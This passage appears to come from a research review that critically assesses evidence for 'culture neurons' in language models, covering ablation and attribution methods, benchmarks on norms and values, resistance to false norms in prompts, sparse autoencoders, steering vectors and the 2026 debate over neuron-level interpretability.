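The percentages are hard to interpret. Yamamoto and colleagues describe the plotted score as the maximum over tokens, which should rarely be zero or negative for a question several dozen tokens long. If they had subtracted the control score first, 38% would be the share of Iranian questions on which the neuron contributed more with the question than without it.

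It is also not unusual for a neuron to contribute to only some of a task's questions. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition and school science questions, and identified the top 10% of neurons for each question. Typically, only about 4% of these neurons were also in the top 10% for at least half of the task's questions. The Iran neuron may therefore reflect how models answer questions in general rather than how they store cultural knowledge. Li and Subramani also found that ablating a task's shared neurons reduced performance on that task far more than on others, so a set of neurons can be specific to a task even if few of them are useful for any one question.

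### Errors in the linear estimate

The attribution score assumes that the answer's probability changes linearly with the neuron's activation, n. Suppose the probability follows an S-shaped curve, P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = 3n − 1. At an activation of 2, P is 0.993 and the gradient is about 0.02, so the score is 0.04. But setting the activation to zero lowers P to 0.27, a loss of 0.72. The score is far too low because the curve is almost flat when P is close to 1. CULNIG may therefore underrate neurons on the questions where the model gives the answer the highest probability. Weighting by probability cannot correct this, since the weight never exceeds 1.

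Researchers have tested the same kind of estimate against activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt instead of with zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak correlation between the estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27). In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error on factual recall for the five components with the largest true effects. It averaged 53% of the range of true effects in Llama-3.1-8B and 61% in Gemma-2-9B. These components were attention heads, while most of CULNIG's neurons are in MLP blocks, so the figures do not transfer directly.

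For MLP neurons, the quality of the estimate depends on the task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, had to measure 32 of the 14,336 neurons in a Gemma-2-9B layer exactly to reduce the total error to 1% for subject–verb agreement. They needed 5,664 for completing facts, which is closer to what BLEnD tests.

Even accurate scores for single neurons would not predict the effect of ablating thousands of them together. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) tested 50 groups of 100 MLP neurons. Adding up the individual neurons' effects suggested that every group was harmful, but ablating the groups showed that 90% were useful. Individual effects can also understate the combined effect when components are redundant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a set of attention heads in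 the small model GPT-2 that can stand in for one another, and ablating all of them had almost twice the effect that their individual effects implied. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found similar backups among six neurons that help a model choose "an" before a vowel.

This objection applies less to the main result, because Yamamoto and colleagues use the estimates only to choose the neurons. They then ablate the whole set and measure accuracy directly, so the 26-point drop in Gemma does not depend on whether the scores add up. The errors do affect the list of neurons, which may include many that do nothing and leave out others that matter, especially those with backups. A single neuron's place in the ranking, such as that of the "top Iran neuron", is therefore less informative than the effect of ablating the whole set.

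One could check the list by selecting neurons separately on each half of the BLEnD questions and comparing the results. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data correlated at only 0.06, although those rankings concerned reasoning text rather than cultural questions.

### Why zero may be the wrong value

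Setting thousands of neurons to zero can put a model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text, and it may then fail for reasons largely unrelated to culture. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls the choice of zero arbitrary and prefers mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a body of text. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 1.5 on all questions and 1.7 on questions about Iran. Mean ablation removes only the extra 0.2, while zeroing also removes the 1.5 that the rest of the model may depend on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence that a component is necessary under complete removal, but not as a measure of its normal role.

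The random controls address part of this objection. Zeroing 8,087 random neurons in gemma-3-12b-it lowered scores by no more than about one point on any test, so zeroing this many neurons is not destructive in itself. Gemma could also still recognise paraphrases without its culture-general neurons. But a random neuron usually matters less than a selected one, so these controls cannot rule out that zeroing the selected neurons disrupts the model more generally. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, but Yamamoto and colleagues report only zeroing.

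The concern is greatest for Llama, where zeroing random neurons lowered scores by 2.4 points on BLEnD, 3.9 on CommonsenseQA and 8.6 on QNLI. Some of Llama's large losses therefore probably come from the intervention itself. Repeating the test with mean ablation would show how much of its 25-point loss on CommonsenseQA remains.

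## Whether norms and values are localised like knowledge

Yamamoto and colleagues selected their culture neurons with factual questions, so it remains unclear whether norms and values are stored in the same neurons as facts. A model might store what Indonesians eat in one set of neurons and how they receive gifts in another. It might also encode how Indonesians receive gifts but still give advice based on American customs unless the prompt mentions Indonesia.

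### Norms and values after ablation

Yamamoto and colleagues also tested their neurons on NormAd's etiquette scenes and WorldValuesBench's survey questions. Ablating the 8,087 culture-general neurons in gemma-3-12b-it lowered accuracy on NormAd from 58.5% to 52.0% and the score on WorldValuesBench from 64.1 to 58.5. When random neurons were ablated instead, the results were 57.6% and 64.0.

These losses look small beside the 26 points the model lost on BLEnD, but its scores here also had less room to fall before reaching chance. Guessing scores 33.3% on NormAd and 49.9 on WorldValuesBench, compared with 25% on BLEnD and CulturalBench. The table shows how much of its above-chance score each model lost without the culture-general neurons.

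| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 67% | 30% | 26% | 39% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 59% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80% | 74% | 70% | 87% |
| phi-4 | 74% | 39% | 30% | Score rose |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 68% | 32% | 30% | Score rose |

By this measure, performance on etiquette questions falls about as much as performance on the factual questions in CulturalBench. BLEnD is the exception, probably because the researchers selected the neurons using other questions from the same benchmark. The results therefore give little reason to think these neurons matter much more for facts than for norms. In phi-4, though, the drop on NormAd was not significantly larger than with random neurons.

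The evidence on values is weaker. The drop in score on WorldValuesBench was statistically significant in only three of the six models. The drop was also small in practice. On a four-point question whose most common answer is at one end of the scale, Gemma's fall from 64.1 to 58.5 means its average error grows from about 1.08 steps to 1.25. Gemma also scored higher, at 60.3, when the researchers ablated the top 2% of MLP neurons than when they ablated the top 1%, so differences of a point or two on this test mean little.

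### Country neurons and etiquette

Ablating the neurons for one country usually harms factual answers about that country most. Yamamoto and colleagues found no such clear pattern on NormAd in any of the six models, and they suggest that these neurons capture less about etiquette and values than about facts.

NormAd has only about 35 scenes per country, so one scene changes a country's score by almost three percentage points. BLEnD's test set has about 650 questions per country. But the version of CulturalBench used in the study has only about 27 per country, and the match still appeared there. Small samples can therefore explain the NormAd result only if the effect is also weaker for etiquette.

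Another possible reason is that a model can judge many scenes without knowing the country. In a similar test by Arif and colleagues, models chose the documented behaviour from two options 70% to 78% of the time when the prompt named no country. If general ideas of politeness are enough to judge many NormAd scenes, ablating the neurons for Iran would not change those answers.

### Selecting neurons with etiquette instead of facts

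To compare norms and knowledge more directly, Yamamoto and colleagues reran their selection method on gemma-3-12b-it, using half of NormAd in place of BLEnD. They tested on the other half, where the intact model scores 55.4%. This selected 7,989 neurons, of which 1,347 are also in the BLEnD set. The table shows how many points the model loses when the researchers ablate each group.

| Neurons ablated | Number | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench |
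|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD set | 8,087 | 26.3 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| NormAd set | 7,989 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| In both sets | 1,347 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Only in the BLEnD set | 6,740 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Only in the NormAd set | 6,642 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| In either set | 14,729 | 29.5 | 20.9 | 8.3 | 9.6 |

Two random sets of this size, drawn from Gemma's 737,280 MLP neurons, would share about 88 neurons, or about 260 if both sets lay in the same third of the layers. The overlap of 1,347 is much larger than chance would explain, although it is only 17% of either set.

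Switching off the neurons found only with NormAd, which tests etiquette, removes 22% of the above-chance score on NormAd but only 5% of that on BLEnD, which tests everyday facts. Switching off the neurons found only with BLEnD removes 33% of the above-chance score on BLEnD and 20% of that on NormAd, a larger overlap than we would expect if facts and norms were stored separately. This asymmetry makes sense because judging a dinner guest in Egypt requires some knowledge of Egypt, while naming an Egyptian snack requires no rule of etiquette.

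Even this partial separation may be overstated. Ablating the neurons found only with NormAd lowers the BLEnD score by 2.0 points, but ablating them when the shared neurons have already been ablated lowers it by a further 7.8 points. The NormAd-only neurons may therefore contribute to factual answers mainly when other neurons are missing.

The low overlap is also hard to interpret, because two sets selected with different halves of BLEnD might share no more than 17% either. The low overlap would then reflect noise in the method rather than a difference between facts and norms. The two selections also used different controls. The researchers removed the whole question for BLEnD but left only the country blank for NormAd. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the NormAd selection may be noisier, since it used 5,048 items instead of 12,701. They conclude that the same neurons can encode both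 knowledge and values, which is reasonable for some of the neurons but does not explain those that affect etiquette and barely affect facts.

### Knowing a norm and applying it by default

All four cultural benchmarks in these experiments specify a culture, and the WorldValuesBench prompts assign the model the role of a person from the country. The scores therefore measure whether a model can use what it knows about a country on request, not what it recommends by default when nothing in the prompt points to a country. A person in Jakarta would get the default recommendation if they asked in English what to do with a wrapped present without saying where they live.

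Arif and colleagues measured both with CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. The documented norm for Indonesia is that the host does not open it immediately. By changing what the prompt contains, the researchers can measure different things:

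| The prompt contains | The answer shows |
|---|---|
| The situation only | What the model recommends by default |
| The situation and the country | Whether it knows the norm and uses it on request |
| The situation, the country and the true norm | Whether it can apply a rule from the prompt |
| The situation, the country and a false norm | Whether it keeps to what it knows despite a contrary claim |

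When no country was named, between 40% and 52% of the free-form advice from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B matched the documented norm. Naming the country raised the share to between 58% and 75%. The models therefore encoded many norms that they did not apply by default.

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers matched the norms of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif and colleagues also measured how far the country's name moved the model's internal state just before the answer. In all three models, naming the United States moved it the least of all 75 countries. The further a country's name moved the state, the more it improved the advice, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

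This default largely disappears in multiple-choice questions. When Gemma chose between two options without being told the country, it did slightly worse on the five English-speaking countries than on the others, although its free-form advice favoured those five by 26 points. A neuron study that used multiple-choice questions could therefore miss the default even if it removed the country from them.

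The models also seem to represent some differences in values between countries. Countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey tended to have similar representations inside the models, with correlations of 0.34 in Llama, 0.28 in Gemma and 0.52 in Qwen. Geography explained only part of this relationship. This shows that information about values is present when the prompt names a country, but it doesn't show that the model acts on those values unprompted.

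### When the prompt contradicts a norm

In the hardest condition, the prompt sets the party in Indonesia and includes the false statement that people there open gifts immediately. Llama's advice still matched the documented norm in 17.6% of its answers, Gemma's in 16.2% and Qwen's in 42.9%. All three did worse than when the prompt gave no information about the culture.

The models had not lost their knowledge. Arif and colleagues blocked attention to the false norm while Llama and Gemma generated their answers. Among scenarios that the models answered correctly when given only the country, resistance to the false norm rose from 25.5% to 88.9% in Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% in Gemma. Qwen's architecture does not allow this intervention, so the researchers overwrote the internal states at the false norm's position instead, and resistance rose from 53.3% to 93.4%.

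Whether a model resists depends heavily on how the prompt presents the norm. Qwen resisted 48% of the time when the prompt gave no source for the norm, 5% when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, and 91% when the user expressed doubt about it.

Training can also improve a model's knowledge of norms while making it worse at using that knowledge. When Arif and colleagues trained the models on answers to questions that named only the country, the share of correct advice rose by 4.5 to 11.8 percentage points, but resistance to false norms fell to between 4% and 15%. Adding examples in which the answer corrects a false norm raised resistance to between 85% and 93%, including for countries absent from the training data. This training taught the models how to treat claims about a culture, rather than facts about particular countries. It also made them follow true norms 5 to 7 percentage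 points less often than before training.

### Predicting the response and controlling it

A linear classifier, or probe, could use the model's internal state to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would resist. Arif and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen resisting answer a higher score than a randomly chosen non-resisting one, where chance is 0.5. The probe reached 0.79 in Llama, 0.84 in Gemma and 0.92 in Qwen, while a probe given only the words of the prompt reached 0.65 to 0.68.

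The response forms around the middle of the model. In Llama, blocking the false norm only in layers 12 to 15 of 32 produced 73% of the effect of blocking it in every layer. In Gemma, blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of 48 produced 86% of the full effect. In Qwen, the country begins to improve the prediction in layers 28 to 34 of 64.

In Qwen, a single sparse-autoencoder feature predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. Switching the feature off left the resistance rate at 46.2%, although the rate should have fallen if the feature caused the resistance. Switching it on raised the rate to 49.5%, and tripling its strength had no further effect. The intervention did affect the model's output, since it changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers.

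Arif and colleagues conclude that many directions in the internal state carry the response by this point and that the feature only reflects it. The feature seems to track whether the answer will depart from the prompt, not whether the norm in the prompt is false. When the prompt gave a true norm, the feature was active on 65% of the answers that failed to follow the norm and only 17% of those that followed it. In Llama and Gemma, no single feature predicted resistance well.

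Qian and Scherrer also found features that indicated the output language but hardly controlled it. A neuron that is reliably active when a model applies an Indonesian norm may likewise have little effect on the answer.

### Respect for a custom

A model can also know a custom and speak of it with contempt. *AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pairs about 24,000 multiple-choice questions on the customs of 22 countries with about 24,000 requests to disparage the same customs. One request is to argue that the Chinese concern with "face" hinders honest communication and that people should abandon it. Two language models score how respectful each answer is. The respect score measures neither knowledge nor the default in the sense above, because a model could defend a custom and still never recommend it unprompted.

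Llama-3.1-8B answered 86.6% of the knowledge questions correctly but had a respect score of only 55.6. Across the seven models in the study, the correlation between knowing a custom and answering respectfully about it was between −0.05 and 0.03. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because the models knew most of the customs and so their knowledge scores varied little. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max both answered more than 93% of the knowledge questions correctly, and their respect scores were 51.4 and 84.6. Qwen3-Max had an advantage, however, because it also wrote the questions and was one of the two judges.

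The researchers then put false information about the customs into the prompt. Llama's accuracy fell by 37 points, while its respect score rose by 6.5. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that respectful answers do not depend on cultural knowledge. But the experiments with false norms suggest that such a prompt overrides knowledge without removing it, so that knowledge may still have influenced the model's answers.

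Kang and colleagues have more limited evidence about neurons. For each task, they compared the middle-layer neurons active on different queries using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons active on both queries divided by the number active on at least one. If each query activates 100 neurons and they have 50 in common, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. The overlap was lower among knowledge questions than among requests to disparage customs. They suggest that models learn specific facts during pretraining, and that later safety training adds a general tendency to respond respectfully.

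That may be right, but the requests also resemble one another more than the factual questions do, since nearly all of them ask for criticism of a custom, and this alone could increase the overlap. More importantly, the researchers compared queries within each task and did not measure how many neurons the two tasks share or ablate any neurons. The result therefore leaves open whether knowledge and respect depend on different neurons.

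A training experiment by Kang and colleagues is better evidence that norms and knowledge can change separately. They trained Llama to prefer respectful, informed answers about Chinese customs. Its respect score across all 22 countries rose by 12 points, while its accuracy on knowledge questions rose by only 0.2.

### Steering a model's values

The closest neuron study of default values concerns broad human values rather than national cultures. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) examined ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including tradition, security and benevolence. They collected a model's answers to real user questions, both without instructions and with an instruction to prioritise a value. In each case they computed a steering vector by taking the model's average internal state for answers that expressed the value and subtracting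 its average for answers that did not. Adding this vector to the model's internal state makes the model express the value more strongly.

The steering worked best in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vector from unprompted answers raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points across five languages, and the vector from prompted answers raised them by 2.21. The two vectors partly overlap, and when the researchers removed from each the part that pointed along the other, the effects fell to 0.47 and 1.62. In free answers, however, the remaining parts had almost equal effects (0.48 and 0.52 on a ten-point scale), so the part specific to unprompted answers looks unimportant only on the questionnaire.

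Han and colleagues also identified MLP neurons that write in these directions. Some match the direction common to both vectors, and others match only the prompted or only the unprompted part. Amplifying either kind could increase expression of a value, but the shared neurons often had the larger effect. The model therefore seems to use some of the same neurons whether it expresses a value on request or spontaneously. Still, the unprompted vector represents how the model expresses tradition when it does so, not how readily it favours tradition over other values by default.

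Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, study something closer to national values. They turned questions from the World Values Survey into dilemmas, because models often give neutral answers to the survey questions themselves. They then steered three open models towards four target cultures along the survey's two main axes, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Steering along one axis also shifted answers along the other. The two axes are correlated in human survey data too, so the models may have learned a real pattern. Even so, an engineer who finds a direction for one value may not be able to change that value alone.

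No study yet seems to have ablated culture neurons and then measured the model's advice when the prompt names no country. Such an experiment is possible because Yamamoto and colleagues and Arif and colleagues both studied a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. One could ablate the culture-general neurons and run CultureLens with and without the country in the prompt. If the neurons only supply knowledge about a country named in the prompt, ablation should worsen advice when the prompt names Indonesia and leave advice unchanged when it names no country. If they also shape the model's default advice, that advice should become less American.

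## Sparse features and directions as alternatives to single neurons

Anthropic (2023) argued that a single neuron is often the wrong unit to search for, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. All the culture-neuron studies assume that single neurons are a sensible unit. If culture neurons also respond to mixtures, a neuron that helps with questions about Iran may also help with chess or a particular English word, and ablating it would harm performance on all of them. Some researchers therefore work with sparse autoencoder features or with directions in the model's internal state.

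### Superposition

The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition. A network that needs more concepts than it has neurons can represent each concept by a combination of neurons and let the combinations overlap. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian holidays | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | 0 | 1 |
| The word "table" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

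Later layers can still distinguish the concepts. To detect "table", a layer can add the two activations and check whether the sum is above 1.2, since the sum is 1.4 for that word and 1 for each of the other concepts. This fails when a text is about Iranian holidays and chess at once, because the sum is then 2. Such texts are rare, so the overlap causes few errors.

A researcher who looked only at neuron 1 might select it as an Iran neuron, because it is more active on questions about Iran than on questions about other countries. Setting it to zero would remove the signal for Iranian holidays, but it would also cut the sum for "table" from 1.4 to 0.7, so the model would no longer detect that word.

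### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this overlap, while the language model itself stays unchanged. Its encoder turns an internal state x into a long list of feature values z. Its decoder then rebuilds the state by adding up one fixed vector d for each feature:

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E is a matrix, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these and the vectors d to minimise

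‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed state. The second penalizes feature use, with weight λ, so that only a few features are active at a time. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest feature values.

In the example, the state for "table" is (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could rebuild it from 0.7 of a holiday vector (1, 0) and 0.7 of a chess vector (0, 1), with feature values that add up to 1.4. With a separate vector (0.7, 0.7) for "table", it needs only one feature with a value of 1. Both solutions rebuild the state exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty on its feature values, so training favours giving "table" its own feature.

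Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and writing a description, often with the help of a language model. They can check whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. They can also raise or lower the feature's value, which adds or removes some of its vector, to test whether the feature affects the output.

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues give superposition as one reason to study languages with features instead of neurons, and they found some features strongly tied to single languages. *Language over Content* used a related tool, the transcoder, to compare cultural questions. A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP block computes instead of reconstructing a hidden state as an autoencoder does.

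### Reconstruction errors and unstable features

The rebuilt state never matches the original exactly. The difference, x − x̂, may contain cultural information that no feature represents, and ablating features does not necessarily remove that information.

The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's states almost as well as the reference. But by a strict criterion, only 2% of its features matched features in the reference, compared with 29% for an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens. They also cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially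 different features, although the features as a whole covered a similar space.

A feature for Iranian weddings in one autoencoder may therefore have no counterpart in another. It may still be useful, since both autoencoders could represent the same information in different ways. But the number of "Iranian features" found in a model would depend as much on the autoencoder as on the model. Researchers should check that a feature reappears in a second autoencoder before treating it as part of the model.

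Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, and even causal tests, can produce plausible explanations for networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For a culture feature, one alternative could be a feature selected in the same way after shuffling the country labels.

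Finally, a well-described feature may have no effect on behaviour. The Qwen feature, for example, predicted resistance to false norms but did not cause it.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes many dimensions of the internal state at once, so nobody has to decide which neuron or feature carries a culture. The usual form adds a vector v with strength λ to the state h at one layer:

h′ = h + λv

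The simplest way to obtain v is to subtract one average state from another, as Han and colleagues did for values. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, compare this method, called CAA, with three others. BiPO learns the vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. SAS takes averages, as CAA does, but of sparse-autoencoder features. YaPO, their own method, learns a vector with one entry per feature:

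h′ = Dec(ReLU(Enc(h) + λv)) + [h − Dec(Enc(h))]

Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder of a finished autoencoder. The part in square brackets adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so a vector of zeros leaves the state unchanged. During training, only v changes. It should increase this quantity:

ln [P_steered(preferred) / P(preferred)] − ln [P_steered(rejected) / P(rejected)]

If steering doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the result is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. The training also reverses the sign of v half the time and rewards the opposite change, so that subtracting the vector pushes the model away from the target culture. Bounhar and colleagues call the vector sparse, but the training objective does not penalize the number of features the vector changes.

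### Fifteen cultures in five languages

Bounhar and colleagues tested the methods on Gemma-2-2B with questions about everyday life in 15 countries or regions. They grouped the countries and regions by language. The Arabic questions, for example, cover Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the Levant and Morocco. Each question has one version that names the user's country and one that does not.

This controls for language much better than the MUREL texts do, because a vector that merely made the model more "Arabic" could not distinguish Morocco from Egypt. The control is incomplete, however, because the model has to infer the country partly from dialect when the prompt does not name it. A vector for Morocco might therefore encode Moroccan Arabic as well as Moroccan customs.

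The multiple-choice scores in the table are harmonic means of accuracy with and without the country's name, in percent. Another language model scored the free answers from 0 to 10, and the table shows the averages over the five languages.

| Test | No steering | CAA (averaged) | SAS (averaged, features) | BiPO (learned) | YaPO (learned, features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Arabic | 20.1 | 19.2 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 23.5 |
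| Multiple choice, English | 34.3 | 44.5 | 42.7 | 40.2 | 49.2 |
| Multiple choice, Hindi | 31.0 | 48.0 | 40.1 | 33.7 | 54.9 |
| Multiple choice, Portuguese | 23.8 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 |
| Multiple choice, Spanish | 24.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 | 27.9 | 37.6 |
| Multiple choice, average | 26.7 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 30.7 | 41.2 |
| Free answers, country named | 5.2 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Free answers, country not named | 4.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

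On multiple-choice questions, YaPO has the highest average score and leads in every language except Spanish. Its scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, stayed within about 0.6 points of the unsteered model's 57.6%, so the gains came with little change in general knowledge.

On free answers, however, YaPO and BiPO do equally well, so learning the vector seems to help but working with sparse features does not. In English, YaPO slightly lowered the score when the prompt named the country, from 6.9 to 6.7. CAA raised multiple-choice accuracy by more than ten points but cut the quality of free answers almost in half, so multiple-choice results alone would have wrongly suggested that it made the model better at culture.

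The gains were smallest in Arabic, although Bounhar and colleagues give closely related Middle Eastern cultures as an example of what sparse features should help separate. For Morocco, accuracy with the country named rose only from 12.6% to 14.0%. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, which they tested only in Arabic, multiple-choice accuracy with the country named rose from 26.8% to 29.5% with BiPO and to 28.1% with YaPO. They did not tune the strength of either method on this model, so tuning could change which one does better.

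YaPO's advantage on the smaller model may also come from the size of its vector, which has about 65,000 adjustable entries, compared with about 2,300 in a dense vector for Gemma-2-2B. Bounhar and colleagues report that YaPO's training loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. They credit the sparse features, but the larger number of entries might explain some of the difference. Replacing the autoencoder with a random one of the same size would show how much.

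Another weakness is that Gemini wrote the "correct" answers, which the researchers then filtered and edited. A vector trained on these answers may partly reflect Gemini's portrayal of Moroccan culture. Bounhar and colleagues also don't seem to report results from using the Egypt vector on questions about Morocco, which would be the equivalent of ablating one country's neurons and testing the model on questions about another.

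Even a vector that passed this test might not correspond to how the model represents Moroccan culture. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Successful steering therefore shows that a vector can produce a behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction for the same purpose on ordinary text.

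### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and called superposition the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons in image models.

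Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In a gated block, the activation can be strong in either direction, so the neuron can add its fixed vector to the running state or subtract it. Cammarata calls the figures preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

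On this view, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and expanded from it. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. If this holds for cultural facts, no single neuron will store what Iranians eat at New Year, but most of the neurons involved should be recognisably related to Iran, food or holidays.

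Single neurons may also be useful for steering models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that vectors taken from individual neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, though their tests concern safety, not culture.

The two camps may partly be describing different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running internal state but not among the neurons, because the state needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would create too much noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 MLP neurons all write to one state with 4,096 dimensions. If Linsefors is right, sparse autoencoders make sense for the running state, where YaPO uses one, but are not needed for culture neurons.

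### Weak activations

The new results also raise a problem for how most studies select culture neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

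LAPE, CAPE and ConAct count every activation above zero equally. If most of these activations hardly affect the output, a neuron can look highly selective for Danish texts because of weak activity alone. This would help explain why ablating CAPE's pure culture neurons did so little in the failed replication. CULNIG is less prone to this problem because it multiplies the activation by its estimated effect on the answer.

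It is less clear how much this matters for the models in the culture studies. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the family that several culture studies use, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. But the number of neurons kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so the larger models are not obviously easier to understand neuron by neuron.

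Counting activations can also treat two functions of a neuron as one. Namazifard and Galke use only the gate value, which can be positive whether the neuron adds its vector or subtracts it. Suppose a neuron adds its vector on texts about Denmark and subtracts it on texts about sailing. Adding and subtracting would each have one function by Cammarata's definition, but CAPE would count both as activity of the same neuron.

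### One job can still be a lexical job

The 2026 results weaken the objection that a culture neuron is probably an arbitrary mixture, but they do much less to show that its one function is cultural. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its single, consistent function is to supply a word. If many answers in a benchmark on religious customs contained "John", an attribution method could identify this neuron as one for Christian culture, and ablating it would lower the score.

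Cammarata mentions a similar case, a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to respond to unrelated texts. In many of those texts, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Tigges and colleagues list a neuron for Colorado, the kind of place a culture study might look for, with a rare second mode for "Tornado". The link could be the shared ending "-ado".

The standards for a good description also do not show whether a neuron responds to a culture or a language. In tests by Tigges and colleagues, a model given only a written description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The description "Iran" would pass such a test easily even if the neuron responded only to the letters I-r-a-n, because random text seldom contains them. Cammarata notes that the number of functions a neuron has depends on whether closely related idioms in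 two languages are counted as one. This choice is the main question when separating culture from language, though it may be a detail for interpretability in general.

Texts that describe the same culture in different words would be more informative. A neuron that responds to "Nowruz" should also respond to "the Iranian new year", to a description of families setting out seven symbolic items in spring, and to the same description in Korean. If it responds only to "Nowruz", it detects only the name. The same test applies to sparse features, since an autoencoder can give the word "Nowruz" its own feature, as it did for "table".

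## In which layers cultural content is stored and used

The argument about inherited culture holds only if cultural content lies in the middle layers, but researchers have reported it in early, middle and late layers. They usually interpret such results using a three-stage account of how models handle several languages.

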